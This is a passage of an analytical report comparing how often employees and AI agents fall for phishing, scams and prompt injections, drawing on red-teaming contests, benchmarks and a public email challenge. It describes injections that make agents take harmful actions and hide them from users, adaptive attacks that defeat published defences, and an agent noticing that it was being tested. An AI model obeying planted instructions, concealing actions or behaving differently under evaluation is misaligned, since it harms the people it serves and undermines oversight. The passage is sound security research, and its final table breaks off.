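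The mix of attacks can greatly change the average failure rate. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports 3,000 attempts to inject instructions into models doing industrial paperwork, of which 65.1% succeeded. In the predictive maintenance task, attacks that falsified information succeeded 97% of the time, while attacks that suppressed information succeeded 27% of the time. A test of that task using only these two types could therefore produce any overall rate between 27% and 97%, depending on the proportion of each.

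In a contest, the rules, prizes and participants determine the mix of attack types. Gray Swan's latest contest uses only indirect prompt injection, so it includes no other types. A prize for every successful attack encourages participants to repeat whatever works, while a prize for new methods encourages variety. The mix also depends on participants' skills, and people who enjoy attacking language models may not be good at forging invoices. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore treat a success rate as an estimate for one distribution of attack goals, which researchers should define before they compare rates.

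Contests of skill have the same problem. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave human teams and autonomous agents the same 17 hacking challenges, each worth 300, 500 or 1,000 points depending on its estimated difficulty. The best agent scored 4,900 of the 7,700 points, enough for second place. But some challenges were harder for one group than the other, so a different selection might have changed the ranking.

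Comparisons are even less reliable when the two groups face different mixes of easy and hard cases, as they do in drills and contests. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, people failed on 12% of mass phishing emails and 54% of personalised ones. Suppose an employer's staff fail at those rates and an agent fails half as often on each kind. If the employer tests its staff with mass emails and a laboratory tests the agent with personalised ones, the staff will fail 12% of the time and the agent 27%. The agent will look more than twice as easy to fool, even though it fails half as often as the staff on either kind of email.

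Differences in the mix of scams have also distorted real results. For *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites reported by victims and authorities, and gave agents running on six models tasks to complete on them. English-language websites deceived the agents 25% of the time, compared with 15% to 22% for other languages. But a third of the English websites were investment scams, which agents were especially bad at resisting, while only 8% of the websites in other European languages were. Within a single kind of fraud, the rates were similar across languages. The comparison of subtle and blatant scams in *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam* was misleading for the same reason.

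### A worked example

The following failure rates are invented. They assume that people never fall for hidden instructions and that agents resist deception better than people do.

| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on deception | 30% | 5% |
| Failure rate on hidden instructions | 0% | 20% |
| Overall, if 80% of attacks are deception | 24% | 8% |
| Overall, if 20% of attacks are deception | 6% | 17% |

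If 80% of attacks use deception, the agents' overall failure rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%, a third of the human rate. If only 20% do, it is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 20% = 17%, nearly three times the human rate. Supporters and critics of agents could therefore agree on every failure rate in the table and still disagree about who is safer, because they assume different mixes of attacks.

To find the mix at which the two groups tie, let *d* be the share of deception. People fail on 30*d* percent of attacks and agents on 5*d* + 20(1 − *d*) percent. These are equal when

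30*d* = 20 − 15*d*, which gives *d* = 20/45, or about 44%.

Both groups fail about 13% of the time when deception makes up 44% of attacks. Agents fail less often than people if the share is higher, and more often if it is lower.

The crossover depends only on the gaps between the groups. Agents are 20 points worse on hidden instructions and 25 points better on deception, so the crossover is 20/(20 + 25), or about 44%. If developers cut the agents' failure rate on hidden instructions from 20% to 4%, close to OpenAI's figure for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, the crossover would fall to 4/(4 + 25), or about 14%. Agents would then do better in most mixes. But as long as hidden instructions sometimes work on agents and never on people, a test that consists almost entirely of hidden instructions would still favour people.

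### When the attacker chooses the attack

An attacker who knows which type of attack works best against each group can use only that type. He can use deception against people, which succeeds 30% of the time, and hidden instructions against agents, which succeed 20% of the time. Each group's failure rate is then its highest rate on any type of attack, regardless of each type's share of the mix used to calculate the average.

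In this example, agents would do better than people even against an attacker who had studied both groups carefully, because agents' worst failure rate is lower than people's. But agents had the higher average failure rate in the mix with 20% deception, so a company that relied on that average would have chosen people, the group such an attacker could trick more easily.

If agents failed on hidden instructions 35% of the time instead of 20%, the attacker would succeed against agents 35% of the time and against people 30% of the time, so people would be safer. But in a test where 80% of attacks are deception, agents would still have the lower average failure rate, at 11% compared with 24% for people. Their low failure rate on deception brings down their average but doesn't protect them from an attacker who uses hidden instructions.

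A company that doesn't know what attackers will do can still use the worst failure rate, because no mix of attacks can produce an average above it. With the original numbers, agents fail at most 20% of the time. If the company's staff currently fail 24% of the time, it would be better off with agents even if every attacker switched to hidden instructions.

Most real attackers are probably somewhere between these two cases. A criminal who sends the same email to a million addresses doesn't choose an attack for each target and may not know whether a person or an agent reads the inbox, so the average is more relevant to him. The worst rate is more relevant to an attacker who has picked one company and has time to study it.

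The worst failure rate depends on how finely we divide the attacks. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, agents running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell for 35% of scams overall but 58% of investment frauds. Results varied even more between individual websites. Of the 363 websites, 186 deceived none of the six models and 13 deceived all six. A fraudster who discovered one of those 13 could copy it. Each model attempted each task only once, so luck may explain some of these results, and picking the worst of many small groups tends to exaggerate its failure rate.

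Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, show that the ranking of two agents can reverse when an attacker adapts to the target. They collected prompt injections, most of them from real web pages, and first tried them unchanged on browser agents in 1,024 tasks. The injections succeeded on 0.49% of tasks against GPT-5.5 and 2.05% against Claude Sonnet 5, or about 5 tasks and 21. A program then revised each failed injection based on the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts. This raised the success rate to 65.23% against GPT-5.5, but only to 30.66% against Sonnet 5.

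GPT-5.5 had looked about four times as safe as Sonnet 5 but turned out to be twice as easy to attack. Both models faced the same limit on attempts, so the extra attempts alone probably don't explain why the ranking reversed. Attacks succeeded less often when they had to change something in an application, not just the agent's answer, but GPT-5.5 was still easier to attack (28.52% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 7.90% against Sonnet 5).

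### When the attacker's goal resembles the user's task

Attacks also differ in what the attacker wants. Many injection tests try to make an agent do something unrelated to the user's request, such as changing a password when the user wanted to schedule a payment. A model might resist these attacks because the mismatch is obvious. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore tested "near-target attacks", whose goals are close to the user's task, such as scheduling the right payment for the wrong day.

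For each task, a language model started from a correct answer or next step, proposed small changes to it, and wrote instructions asking for each one. Models and human reviewers checked that the changes were wrong or harmful, since a different answer can also be acceptable. The researchers then used the same attacks on all seven models, without adapting them to any. The agent tasks included those in AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs in banking, travel, messaging and office work. The language tasks involved answering questions about documents, summarising them and completing code.

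| Success rate of a single attempt | Unrelated goal | Goal close to the task |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 13.7% |
| AgentDojo: Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 6.2% |
| Language tasks: GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 15.9% |
| Language tasks: Claude Opus 5 | 0.8% | 7.6% |

On AgentDojo, when the attacker had one attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Kimi K3, a Chinese model, if the attacker's goal was unrelated and worse if it was close. But there is very little evidence for the lead on unrelated goals. The percentages are consistent with about 130 attempts on each model, with one success against GPT-5.6 Sol and two against Kimi K3. One more success against GPT-5.6 Sol would have produced a tie. When the attacker had three attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly worse on unrelated goals too (2.3% compared with 1.5%), so the models ranked the same on both kinds of goal.

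The increase for close goals is more convincing, with roughly 20 successful attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol and 9 against Kimi K3. Some of it may come from how the researchers measured success. For unrelated goals they checked whether the attack had changed the simulated environment, while for close goals they usually checked only whether the agent gave the specified command. On AgentDyn, another set of agent tasks, the two models did about equally badly on close goals (14.4% and 14.7%).

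The language tasks provide stronger evidence that the order can change, because each model faced 4,197 attempts with unrelated goals and 4,197 with close goals. With unrelated goals, about 4 attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 against Claude Opus 5. With close goals, about 670 succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol and 320 against Opus 5. The order also changed when the attacker had three attempts.

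GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate is 0.7 points lower than Opus 5's on unrelated goals and 8.3 points higher on close ones. By the crossover formula, its average is lower only if close goals make up less than 0.7/(0.7 + 8.3), or about 8%, of attacks. Raising their share from zero to 10% would therefore move GPT-5.6 Sol from first to second.

Many of these errors would do little damage. Gong and colleagues ran a separate set of attacks with close goals that were also harmful, such as paying too much. On AgentDojo, these succeeded 2.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.5% against Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol again did slightly better, though only a few attacks succeeded against either model. On the language tasks, Opus 5 also did better again, at 1.5% compared with 6.3%.

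An attack's wording can affect the average failure rate much as its goal can. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, attacks on copies of popular websites fooled agents 25% of the time on average, but mentioning the user's specific task could make an attack six times as successful. The average would have been higher if more attacks had mentioned the task.

These experiments compare models only with one another. People, like models, may be worse at noticing a wrong date in a document than a strange request for a password. If so, close goals would raise both groups' failure rates, and nobody knows which rate would rise more.

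### When an average is a fair summary

Supporters of agents can reply that averages are still informative under the right conditions. One such condition is that the same group does better on every type of attack. If people fail at rate *p*ᵢ on type *i* and agents at rate *a*ᵢ, and both face the same mix, the difference between their averages is

*w*₁(*p*₁ − *a*₁) + *w*₂(*p*₂ − *a*₂) + … + *w*ₙ(*p*ₙ − *a*ₙ).

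If agents do at least as well as people on every type, none of these terms is negative, so no mix can give agents the higher average failure rate.

Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna fell for 11% of scams and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 35%. Luna's rate was lower on 13 of the 14 families of fraud and equal on the other, so its lead doesn't depend on how common each family is. Its lead over Claude Haiku 5.5, which fell for 18%, may depend on the mix. Luna did worse on subscription traps (22% compared with 12%), so a mix with enough of them would reverse the order. But that difference is about 7 websites compared with 4, and could easily be due to chance.

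Establishing such an advantage takes a lot of data, because researchers need a reliable failure rate for each type of attack. For each type, they would need about 430 attempts on each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 5% and 10%. With 14 types, that comes to about 6,000 attempts on people and 6,000 on agents. They would also have to include every important type, since the order could reverse on one they left out.

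Security comparisons must also count failures the same way for both groups. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods of getting models to comply with forbidden requests. Translating the requests into less widely used languages ranked first, with a 96.0% success rate, when any response without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success. It ranked last, at 2.7%, when another model judged whether the response was specific and convincing. Comparing people's clicks with agents' completed payments could likewise rank the two groups wrongly.

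Neither people nor agents currently do better on every type of attack, because hidden instructions work only on agents and familiar mass phishing works mainly on people. A company could reasonably leave hidden instructions out of the comparison if it removed all text invisible to a person from emails before agents read them. Agents would then need to do better only on the remaining attacks, including instructions in plain view.

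The other condition is that we know how often each type of attack occurs in practice. We could then measure each group's failure rate on each type and weight the results by those frequencies. Knowing the frequencies requires a record of the attacks that reach a workplace, including those that fail and those that nobody notices.

The collection by Chen, Zhang and colleagues is a partial record of this kind, drawn from web pages that a browser agent read in real use between September 2025 and September 2026. A detector and a set of text patterns selected about 1.15 million pages. The researchers removed duplicates, had three models examine the rest, and kept about 58,000 pages that appeared to contain an injection. Further checks reduced these to 32,187. The collection lacks any injections that the initial selection missed, so the shares partly reflect what the detector is good at finding.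 It also excludes email and ordinary deception such as false invoices.

Even a perfect record of all attacks wouldn't give the right mix for every company, because jobs and permissions differ. The agents that Wu and colleagues tested went ahead with 28% of payment scams but only 2% of scams that asked for credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. An average across both would overstate the risk for an agent that can't make payments and understate it for one that mainly pays bills.

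Attackers may also change their methods when a company replaces its staff with agents, because they chose the current mix of attacks to work on people. Suppose that 80% of attacks on the company are deception, and that agents fail on 5% of deception and 35% of hidden instructions, as in the altered example. Based on its records, the company would expect agents to reduce its failure rate from 24% to 11%. But if attackers switch to using hidden instructions 80% of the time, the agents will fail 29% of the time. The company should therefore compare how staff perform against current attacks with how agents would perform against the attacks they will face, but it can't observe those attacks until agents are doing the job.

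## Whether contest conditions resemble real use

Supporters of agents rely heavily on public contests, in which only about 3% of attacks succeed. A company can use that figure to predict its losses only if the contest resembles its agent's job and the contestants resemble the criminals who will write to the agent. Contests make attacks easier in some ways than they are in real life and harder in others, and tests on people have their own distortions.

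### How the two largest contests worked

The Agent Red Teaming Challenge ran for a month in spring 2025 on a website run by Gray Swan. Zou and colleagues wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools, rules for the agent and a specific violation of those rules that participants had to cause. In one, participants had to get an assistant to disclose another patient's medical records. The agents ran on 22 models, whose names the organisers hid. Participants could chat with an agent directly or plant instructions in something it would read, such as a log file, and they saw the result immediately.

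Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts. An attempt succeeded if the agent leaked confidential information, adopted a forbidden goal, produced prohibited content or used a tool in a prohibited way. An automated judge ruled first, and participants could appeal to staff at the UK's AI Security Institute. About 62,000 attempts (3.5%) succeeded. Not all of these would hurt an employer. Gray Swan (2025) lists doing all of a student's homework as an example of a violation.

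That average also combines direct and indirect attacks, which succeeded at very different rates. Zou and colleagues report that 5.7% of direct attacks and 27.1% of indirect attacks succeeded, using a different count in which the overall rate was 12.7%. The overall rate therefore probably understates the risk for an agent that handles email.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week contest that used only indirect attacks and had 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. Each scenario began partway through an ordinary task, such as checking the user's inbox for urgent messages. The participant wrote part of one email, file or web page that the agent was about to read. In the inbox scenario, the participant tried to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline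 as read and leave it out of its summary.

In most scenarios, the attack also had to escape the user's notice. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final reply concealed it. Participants made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%).

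The concealment rule makes agents look safer than they are, because an employer loses the money whether or not the agent mentions the payment afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the other conditions in about 53% of those cases, which gives the published 8.5%. Opus 4.5 met the other conditions in only 24% of the cases where it took the harmful action, so it must have taken that action in roughly 2% of attempts, about four times its published rate.

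Different scoring methods can also give different results for the same behaviour. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injections, a language model counted 19.6% of attacks as successful, while a set of fixed checks counted 15.4%.

### How prizes shaped the attacks

The 2025 contest paid $171,800 to 161 people. Its main leaderboard ranked participants by their number of different successes, with ties broken by speed. Further prizes went to the first person to defeat a particular model in a particular scenario. If a different success means a new combination of model and scenario, the maximum was 22 × 44 = 968. Five participants tied at 924, so they apparently succeeded at nearly all of the combinations.

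Under these rules, a participant who has made an agent fail in one scenario gains more by moving to the next scenario than by perfecting the attack. A criminal perfects the attack instead, because once a trick gets one invoice paid, he can use it on the next.

The rewards were also small. The 2025 contest paid about $2.80 per successful attack, and the Arena's $40,000 prize pool came to less than $5 per successful attack. People also enter contests for fun and reputation, so the prizes don't measure their effort exactly. But few participants would spend weeks researching one target for a few dollars, while a criminal might do so for $129,000, the average loss in business email compromise complaints to the FBI.

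Contest results also depend on the participants' skill. Dziemian and colleagues note that a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Many of the other attempts were by beginners, whose failures lower the average success rate without showing how the agent would cope with an expert.

### Why every model failed although few attacks worked

In both contests, at least one attack succeeded against every model. This can happen even when attacks rarely work, because participants made so many attempts. In the 2025 contest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning had the best record, with 1,613 failures in 110,089 conversations, or 1.47%. That is an average of about 2,500 conversations and 37 failures per scenario. Even if attacks in a scenario worked only 0.15% of the time, 2,500 independent attempts would have about a 98% chance of producing at least one success.

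A report that every model failed is therefore weak evidence of how often any of them would fail at work. It also doesn't mean that every model failed in every scenario. In the Arena, nobody defeated Opus 4.5 in 24 of the main contest's 37 scenarios. But participants made only about 12,000 attempts on it, or roughly 325 per scenario. By the rule of three, 325 failed attempts are consistent with a success rate of up to 0.9%, even if we treat the attempts as independent.

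The success rate per attempt also counts attacks that Arena participants tried but never submitted for judging. They could see the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it, and they submitted only about a quarter of their attempts. Dividing successes by submissions instead of attempts raises the rate from 3.2% to 12.8%.

An attacker who has already found effective attacks can do much better than the average participant. After the 2025 contest, Zou and colleagues tried 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models. With one attempt per scenario, models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and within ten attempts most models did so in nearly all of them. Newer models show a similar gap. Opus 4.5 failed on 0.5% of attempts in the Arena, but it failed 4.7% of the time against a single "very strong" attack in another Gray Swan test, according to The Decoder's *Claude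 Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

The contest average is more relevant to a company worried about amateurs, while the rate for selected attacks is more relevant to a company worried about criminals who buy or copy methods that already work.

### What later rounds found

Gray Swan has run 19 public contests since September 2024, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives results for one that ended on 27 November 2026.

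| Contest | Models | Lowest rate per attempt | Highest rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming Challenge, 2025 | 22 | 1.5% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning) | 6.5% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, reported 2026 | 13 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Hazard Hunt, November 2026 | 24 | 0.3% (GPT-6.1 Terra) | 11.4% (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) |

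The best models' rates have fallen, which fits the forecast that agents will become harder to trick. But the three contests had different scenarios and rules, so the table can't show how much of the fall comes from better models. The highest rate rose over the same period, so a company can't assume that a recent model is safe.

A change in who takes part could also affect the success rates. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that attacks on agents take much more technical skill than early attacks on chatbots, and that fewer people are now able and willing to make them. The best performer in the original contests was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking models. Success rates could fall without any improvement in the models if people like him drop out, or rise if only the experts remain.

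Tests that use the same attacks on every model avoid this problem. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a benchmark of indirect injections in which a single attempt succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 0.2% against Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic describes its later Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the external benchmark of indirect injections. Schneier thinks that preventing prompt injection in general is impossible, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

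### Attacks developed for a particular model

Fixed attacks have their own weakness because developers can train their models to resist them. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its latest models had reached the ceiling on common robustness tests. It developed GPT-Red, its automated attacker, partly for this reason.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows that a perfect score on such a test can mean little. The company planted the same kind of message, written to look as if it came from the user, in 949 simulated tasks and tried it on 11 models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never fell for it. The rule of three would put its failure rate below about 0.3%, but only for that one attack. Agents running on the same model fell for 35% of the rebuilt scam websites in *ScamWorld*. Reflection AI warns that a model with no failures on this test could still fail against other attacks.

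*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports no successful attacks in 140 multi-step browser tests on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Attacks modelled on four well-known studies failed in all 40 trials. The researchers don't conclude that these agents are safe, because they suspect that handwritten attacks resemble the ones models have learned to reject, while an automated search finds unfamiliar wording that could still work.

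*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, the US standards agency, gives the clearest measurement of this effect. CAISI staff tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's simulated office. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. They then worked with the UK's AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for that model, using some of the office tasks and keeping the rest for the final test. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on the remaining tasks.

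Those tasks played no part in developing the attack, so the increase can't come from fitting it to particular examples. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's banking, travel and messaging environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target company.

CAISI also found that an average success rate can obscure very different levels of danger. Across five harmful tasks, the average was 57% on the first attempt and 80% when testers made 25 attempts at each. Success rates were high for running a malicious program, which could give an attacker control of the computer, and low for stealing files on a large scale.

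The model is now two years old, so 81% is not a reliable estimate for a current agent. However, the *BrowseSafe++* tests showed that the effect of adapting the attack persisted in 2026 models.

Adding a defence around the model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search and human attackers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

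Two of the defences try to keep the model on its real task, one by marking the text it can trust and the other by repeating the user's request after the outside material. In AgentDojo, standard attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time. An automated search that revised its attacks based on the results succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The researchers also held a contest with over 500 participants, who defeated every scenario in a set where the fixed attacks had defeated none.

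These figures describe attackers with few limits. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power, and some of their methods require access to the model's internals, which a criminal attacking a commercial agent wouldn't have. They wanted to know whether the defences could fail, not how much an attacker would have to spend. They also tested each defence alone, although a company can combine several.

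Some newer defences hold up better. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes small models trained on a deliberately varied set of attacks. Standard attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who rewrote their text for around 250 tries did much better, succeeding on up to 10% of 40 tasks that the researchers had chosen as weak spots.

Adapting an attack used to require skilled people, but AI systems can now do more of the work. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) finds that more capable models make better attackers. Criminals who couldn't afford to tailor an attack to one company's agent may soon be able to. The same is true of attacks on people, as the experiments with automated spear phishing showed.

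### The assistant that 2,000 people tried to trick

The best-known evidence on the other side is the public email challenge described in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026). Over 2,000 people sent more than 6,000 emails to Irarrázaval's assistant, Fiu, without extracting the secret. Fiu had a few lines of instructions never to reveal credentials, run commands or send data elsewhere because of something in an email. Most of the attackers came after the challenge reached the front page of the technology forum Hacker News. They posed as administrators, auditors and people dealing with an emergency, and wrote in several languages.

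Part of this success may come from Fiu at first reading the emails in batches. When a batch began with obvious attacks, Fiu became more suspicious of everything that followed. Irarrázaval noticed this and changed the system to process each email separately.

Fiu also worked out that it was in a test. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a "coordinated security exercise rather than organic malicious activity". Some people had written to congratulate it on reaching the top of Hacker News, and it replied to one that the praise could be an attempt to build rapport before asking for sensitive information. An agent in an ordinary inbox gets no such clues. It might receive one false invoice among hundreds of real ones, and it would be useless if it suspected every friendly customer.

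Fiu also had no customers to serve, so it could refuse every request without letting anyone down. Irarrázaval had told it not to reply to emails, because replying to all of them would have cost too much. It could still reply, and persuading it to do so was part of the challenge, but most attackers got no answer to learn from. Irarrázaval thinks an attack spread over 20 emails with replies would be more dangerous than 20 separate attempts, and says he would let Fiu answer everybody if cost weren't a concern.

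The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.05% only if the 6,000 emails were independent, but one person sent 20 variations in four minutes. If the emails contained only 100 distinct approaches, the upper bound would be about 3%, the same as the rate at which university staff gave up their credentials in some phishing drills. The number 100 is a guess, but the bound depends much more on the number of distinct approaches than on the number of emails.

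Large collections of attacks often contain this kind of repetition. The Arena's organisers removed exact duplicates but not rewordings, and 63 of the successful attacks were near copies of one another, all from the same participant. Zorz reports an experiment in which one automated tool found 7,132 working attacks and another found 4,282. The model trained on the larger collection did worse against new attacks, failing on 19 of 40 difficult tasks, while the model trained on the smaller one failed on 11. The researchers think this is partly because the tools kept rewording the same few tricks.

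The model that protected Fiu's secrets has failed elsewhere. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, the same combination Fiu used, on simulated work that included legal filings and confidential correspondence. Indirect attacks succeeded 12.5% of the time. According to VentureBeat, the attack that often succeeded when Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. The attacks, tools and tasks all differed from those in the email challenge, so these results don't contradict the model's perfect record there, but they do show that the record applies to one set-up and not to the model in general.

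Willison (2026) saw the result as an encouraging sign that the labs' training works, but wrote that 6,000 failed attempts provide "no guarantees" against a more sophisticated attacker. Irarrázaval is less worried about prompt injection than he was, but he still wouldn't trust an agent with unlimited permissions. Both positions are reasonable. The experiment is good evidence that a well-trained model with simple instructions can resist a crowd of mostly casual attackers who get no replies.

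### What happens to people in a study

People also behave differently when they know researchers are watching, and how their behavior changes depends on what the researchers tell them. Participants who sorted emails for NEST-Phish knew that some were fraudulent, which probably made them more careful than they would be at work. In the spear-phishing experiment by Heiding and colleagues, participants expected marketing emails, which probably made them less careful. Workplace drills largely avoid both problems because employees don't know which email is fake. They may know that their employer runs drills, but they still have to get through their real inboxes.

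Other features of laboratory studies make people look worse than they are. In the experiment with commands in fine print, participants risked only an invented person's data, whereas a payments clerk who sends $100,000 to a criminal may lose his job. The clerk therefore has more reason to check than a participant does, though the losses reported to the FBI show that people are still fooled when real money is at stake.

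Participants also usually work alone, whereas employees can ask a colleague whether the boss really sent a message, or call the boss to check. Employees also benefit when colleagues they never speak to report a suspicious email. A study that records only each person's own decision doesn't measure this protection.

Other differences help people do better in a study than at work. A participant in a laboratory has one task, while an employee may have customers waiting, 80 unread emails and a meeting in five minutes. So it's unclear whether people do better or worse at work overall. Nobody appears to have measured this by giving the same employees the same attacks in both settings.

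Some of these differences disappear for agents. An agent has no salary or reputation to lose in a contest or at work, so the lack of stakes doesn't make a test less realistic. A company can also test a copy of its agent, with the same instructions and tools, on simulated email, whereas it can't copy an employee, who will remember the test.

### Which side each difference favours

The table compares the usual tests with real use. "Favours agents" means the tests make agents look safer, relative to people, than they would be in real use.

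| Difference | In tests | In real use | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of attacks | Every contest attempt is an attack; drills send roughly one a month | A few attacks among many ordinary messages | Neither in most contests; favours agents in the email challenge |
| Permissions | The agent always has the tool that the attacker needs | The company can withhold tools or set limits | Favours people |
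| Safeguards | Contests often omit approval steps; drills bypass email filters | Filters, limits and approvals may stop the harm | Neither overall, because both sides lose protection |
| Attackers' knowledge | Arena participants see the conversation and know which action they need | Attackers usually have to guess | Favours people |
| Attackers' effort | Many contest attempts are casual; drills don't adapt to the employee | Ranges from mass mailings to weeks of research | Neither; both look safer than against a determined attacker |
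| Length of the attack | The Arena and most drills allow one message | Fraudsters can build trust over many messages | Neither; both look safer than in a long fraud |
| Definition of success | The Arena usually requires concealment; drills often count a click | The employer cares about the loss | Favours agents |
| Awareness of testing | Fiu recognised a test; some participants expect phishing | Attacks arrive unannounced | Favours agents in the email challenge, people in sorting tests |
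| Stakes and colleagues | Laboratory participants have little to lose and nobody to ask | Employees risk their jobs and can ask others | Favours agents in laboratory studies |

The attackers' knowledge clearly matters in the Arena. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message, but that bound applies only to the attackers and rules in their contest. They also say the rates don't measure a model's security in real use, because participants spread their effort unevenly. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI still values such contests because people keep inventing new attacks, as criminals do, while a fixed benchmark becomes outdated.

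Safeguards can greatly reduce the success of attacks. Reflection AI added a short policy to its agent software, telling the agent to treat outside material as data and ignore any instructions in it. In the company's version of AgentDojo, this cut the success rate of attacks on the weakest model from 43.4% to 1.1%. A contest that tested that model without the policy would greatly exaggerate the risk to a company that used the model with it. But Reflection AI tried the policy against only one fixed attack, and Nasr and colleagues defeated similar defences by adapting their attacks to them. In the graphical interface test that VentureBeat describes, safeguards reduced the success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to only 57.1%.

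It's also unclear whether agents recognise contests as tests. Each Arena scenario began with an ordinary task, so unlike Fiu, an agent didn't see thousands of attacks arrive. The coding scenarios used transcripts of real work, and attacks succeeded less often there (2.5%) than in the scenarios with other tools (4.8%). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the real transcripts may resemble what models saw in safety training. If so, an artificial test can make an agent look less safe than it is in real use.

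A company can't correct a contest result by counting the table rows that favour each side, because the effects differ in size and few researchers have measured them. Adapting the attack raised CAISI's success rate more than sevenfold, and a few lines of instructions cut Reflection AI's about 40-fold. Either change is large enough to reverse a comparison between a 3% failure rate for agents and a 12% click rate for employees.

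## From failure rates to harm: repeated attempts, shared weaknesses and the size of losses

Even if a company knew exactly how often its staff and its agent fall for attacks, it wouldn't know which of them would cost it more. The cost also depends on how many attacks each faces and how much money each mistake loses. If an operator faces *n* attempts in a year, falls for a share *p* of them and loses *c* dollars each time on average, the expected loss for the year is

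*L* = *n* × *p* × *c*.

Suppose an employee faces 1,000 attempts a year, falls for 3% of them and loses $2,000 each time one succeeds. The expected loss is $60,000 a year. An agent that falls for 0.5% of the same attempts, and loses the same amount each time, would have an expected loss of $10,000. But if the agent faced 3,000 attempts and lost $5,000 to each successful one, its expected loss would be $75,000, which is more than the employee's even though each attempt is only a sixth as likely to succeed.

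An agent could easily face more attempts than an employee. It reads every email, including those an employee would never open. It may also answer within seconds, which lets an attacker try again sooner. But fraudsters can also phone an employee or turn up at the office, which doesn't work on an agent that only handles email.

The loss per failure is harder to estimate. The FBI's average for business email compromise may be too high, because victims probably report large losses more often than small ones, and there is no similar figure for agents. *Agents of Chaos* describes agents that obeyed people other than their owners, with results including unintended access, altered files and runaway use of computing resources, but these cases don't establish an average loss. Employers can also reduce the loss per failure by limiting what a human or agent can pay or send.

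### How a small failure rate grows with repetition

For some losses, only the first success matters. An attacker who has the administrator's password gains nothing by obtaining it again, so the company needs to know how likely he is to succeed at least once. For *n* independent attempts, this probability is again

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Number of attempts | Operator who fails 0.5% of the time | Operator who fails 3% of the time |
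|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 3% |
| 10 | 5% | 26% |
| 100 | 39% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99% | Almost 100% |

The operator with the lower rate is much safer if the attacker gets 10 attempts, but hardly safer if he gets 1,000. Facing more attempts can also cancel out the advantage of a lower rate. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time and faces about 600 attempts is as likely to give up the password as an employee who fails 3% of the time and faces 100.

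### What laboratories report for one attempt and for many

Some developers now publish attack success rates for different numbers of attempts in their system cards, which report a new model's test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results from a Gray Swan test of indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan took successful attacks from its public contests and chose 1,804 that had worked well across different models. Schneier quotes results for GPT-5.6 Sol from an earlier version of the same test. The last column shows what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

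| Model | 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 | Predicted within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
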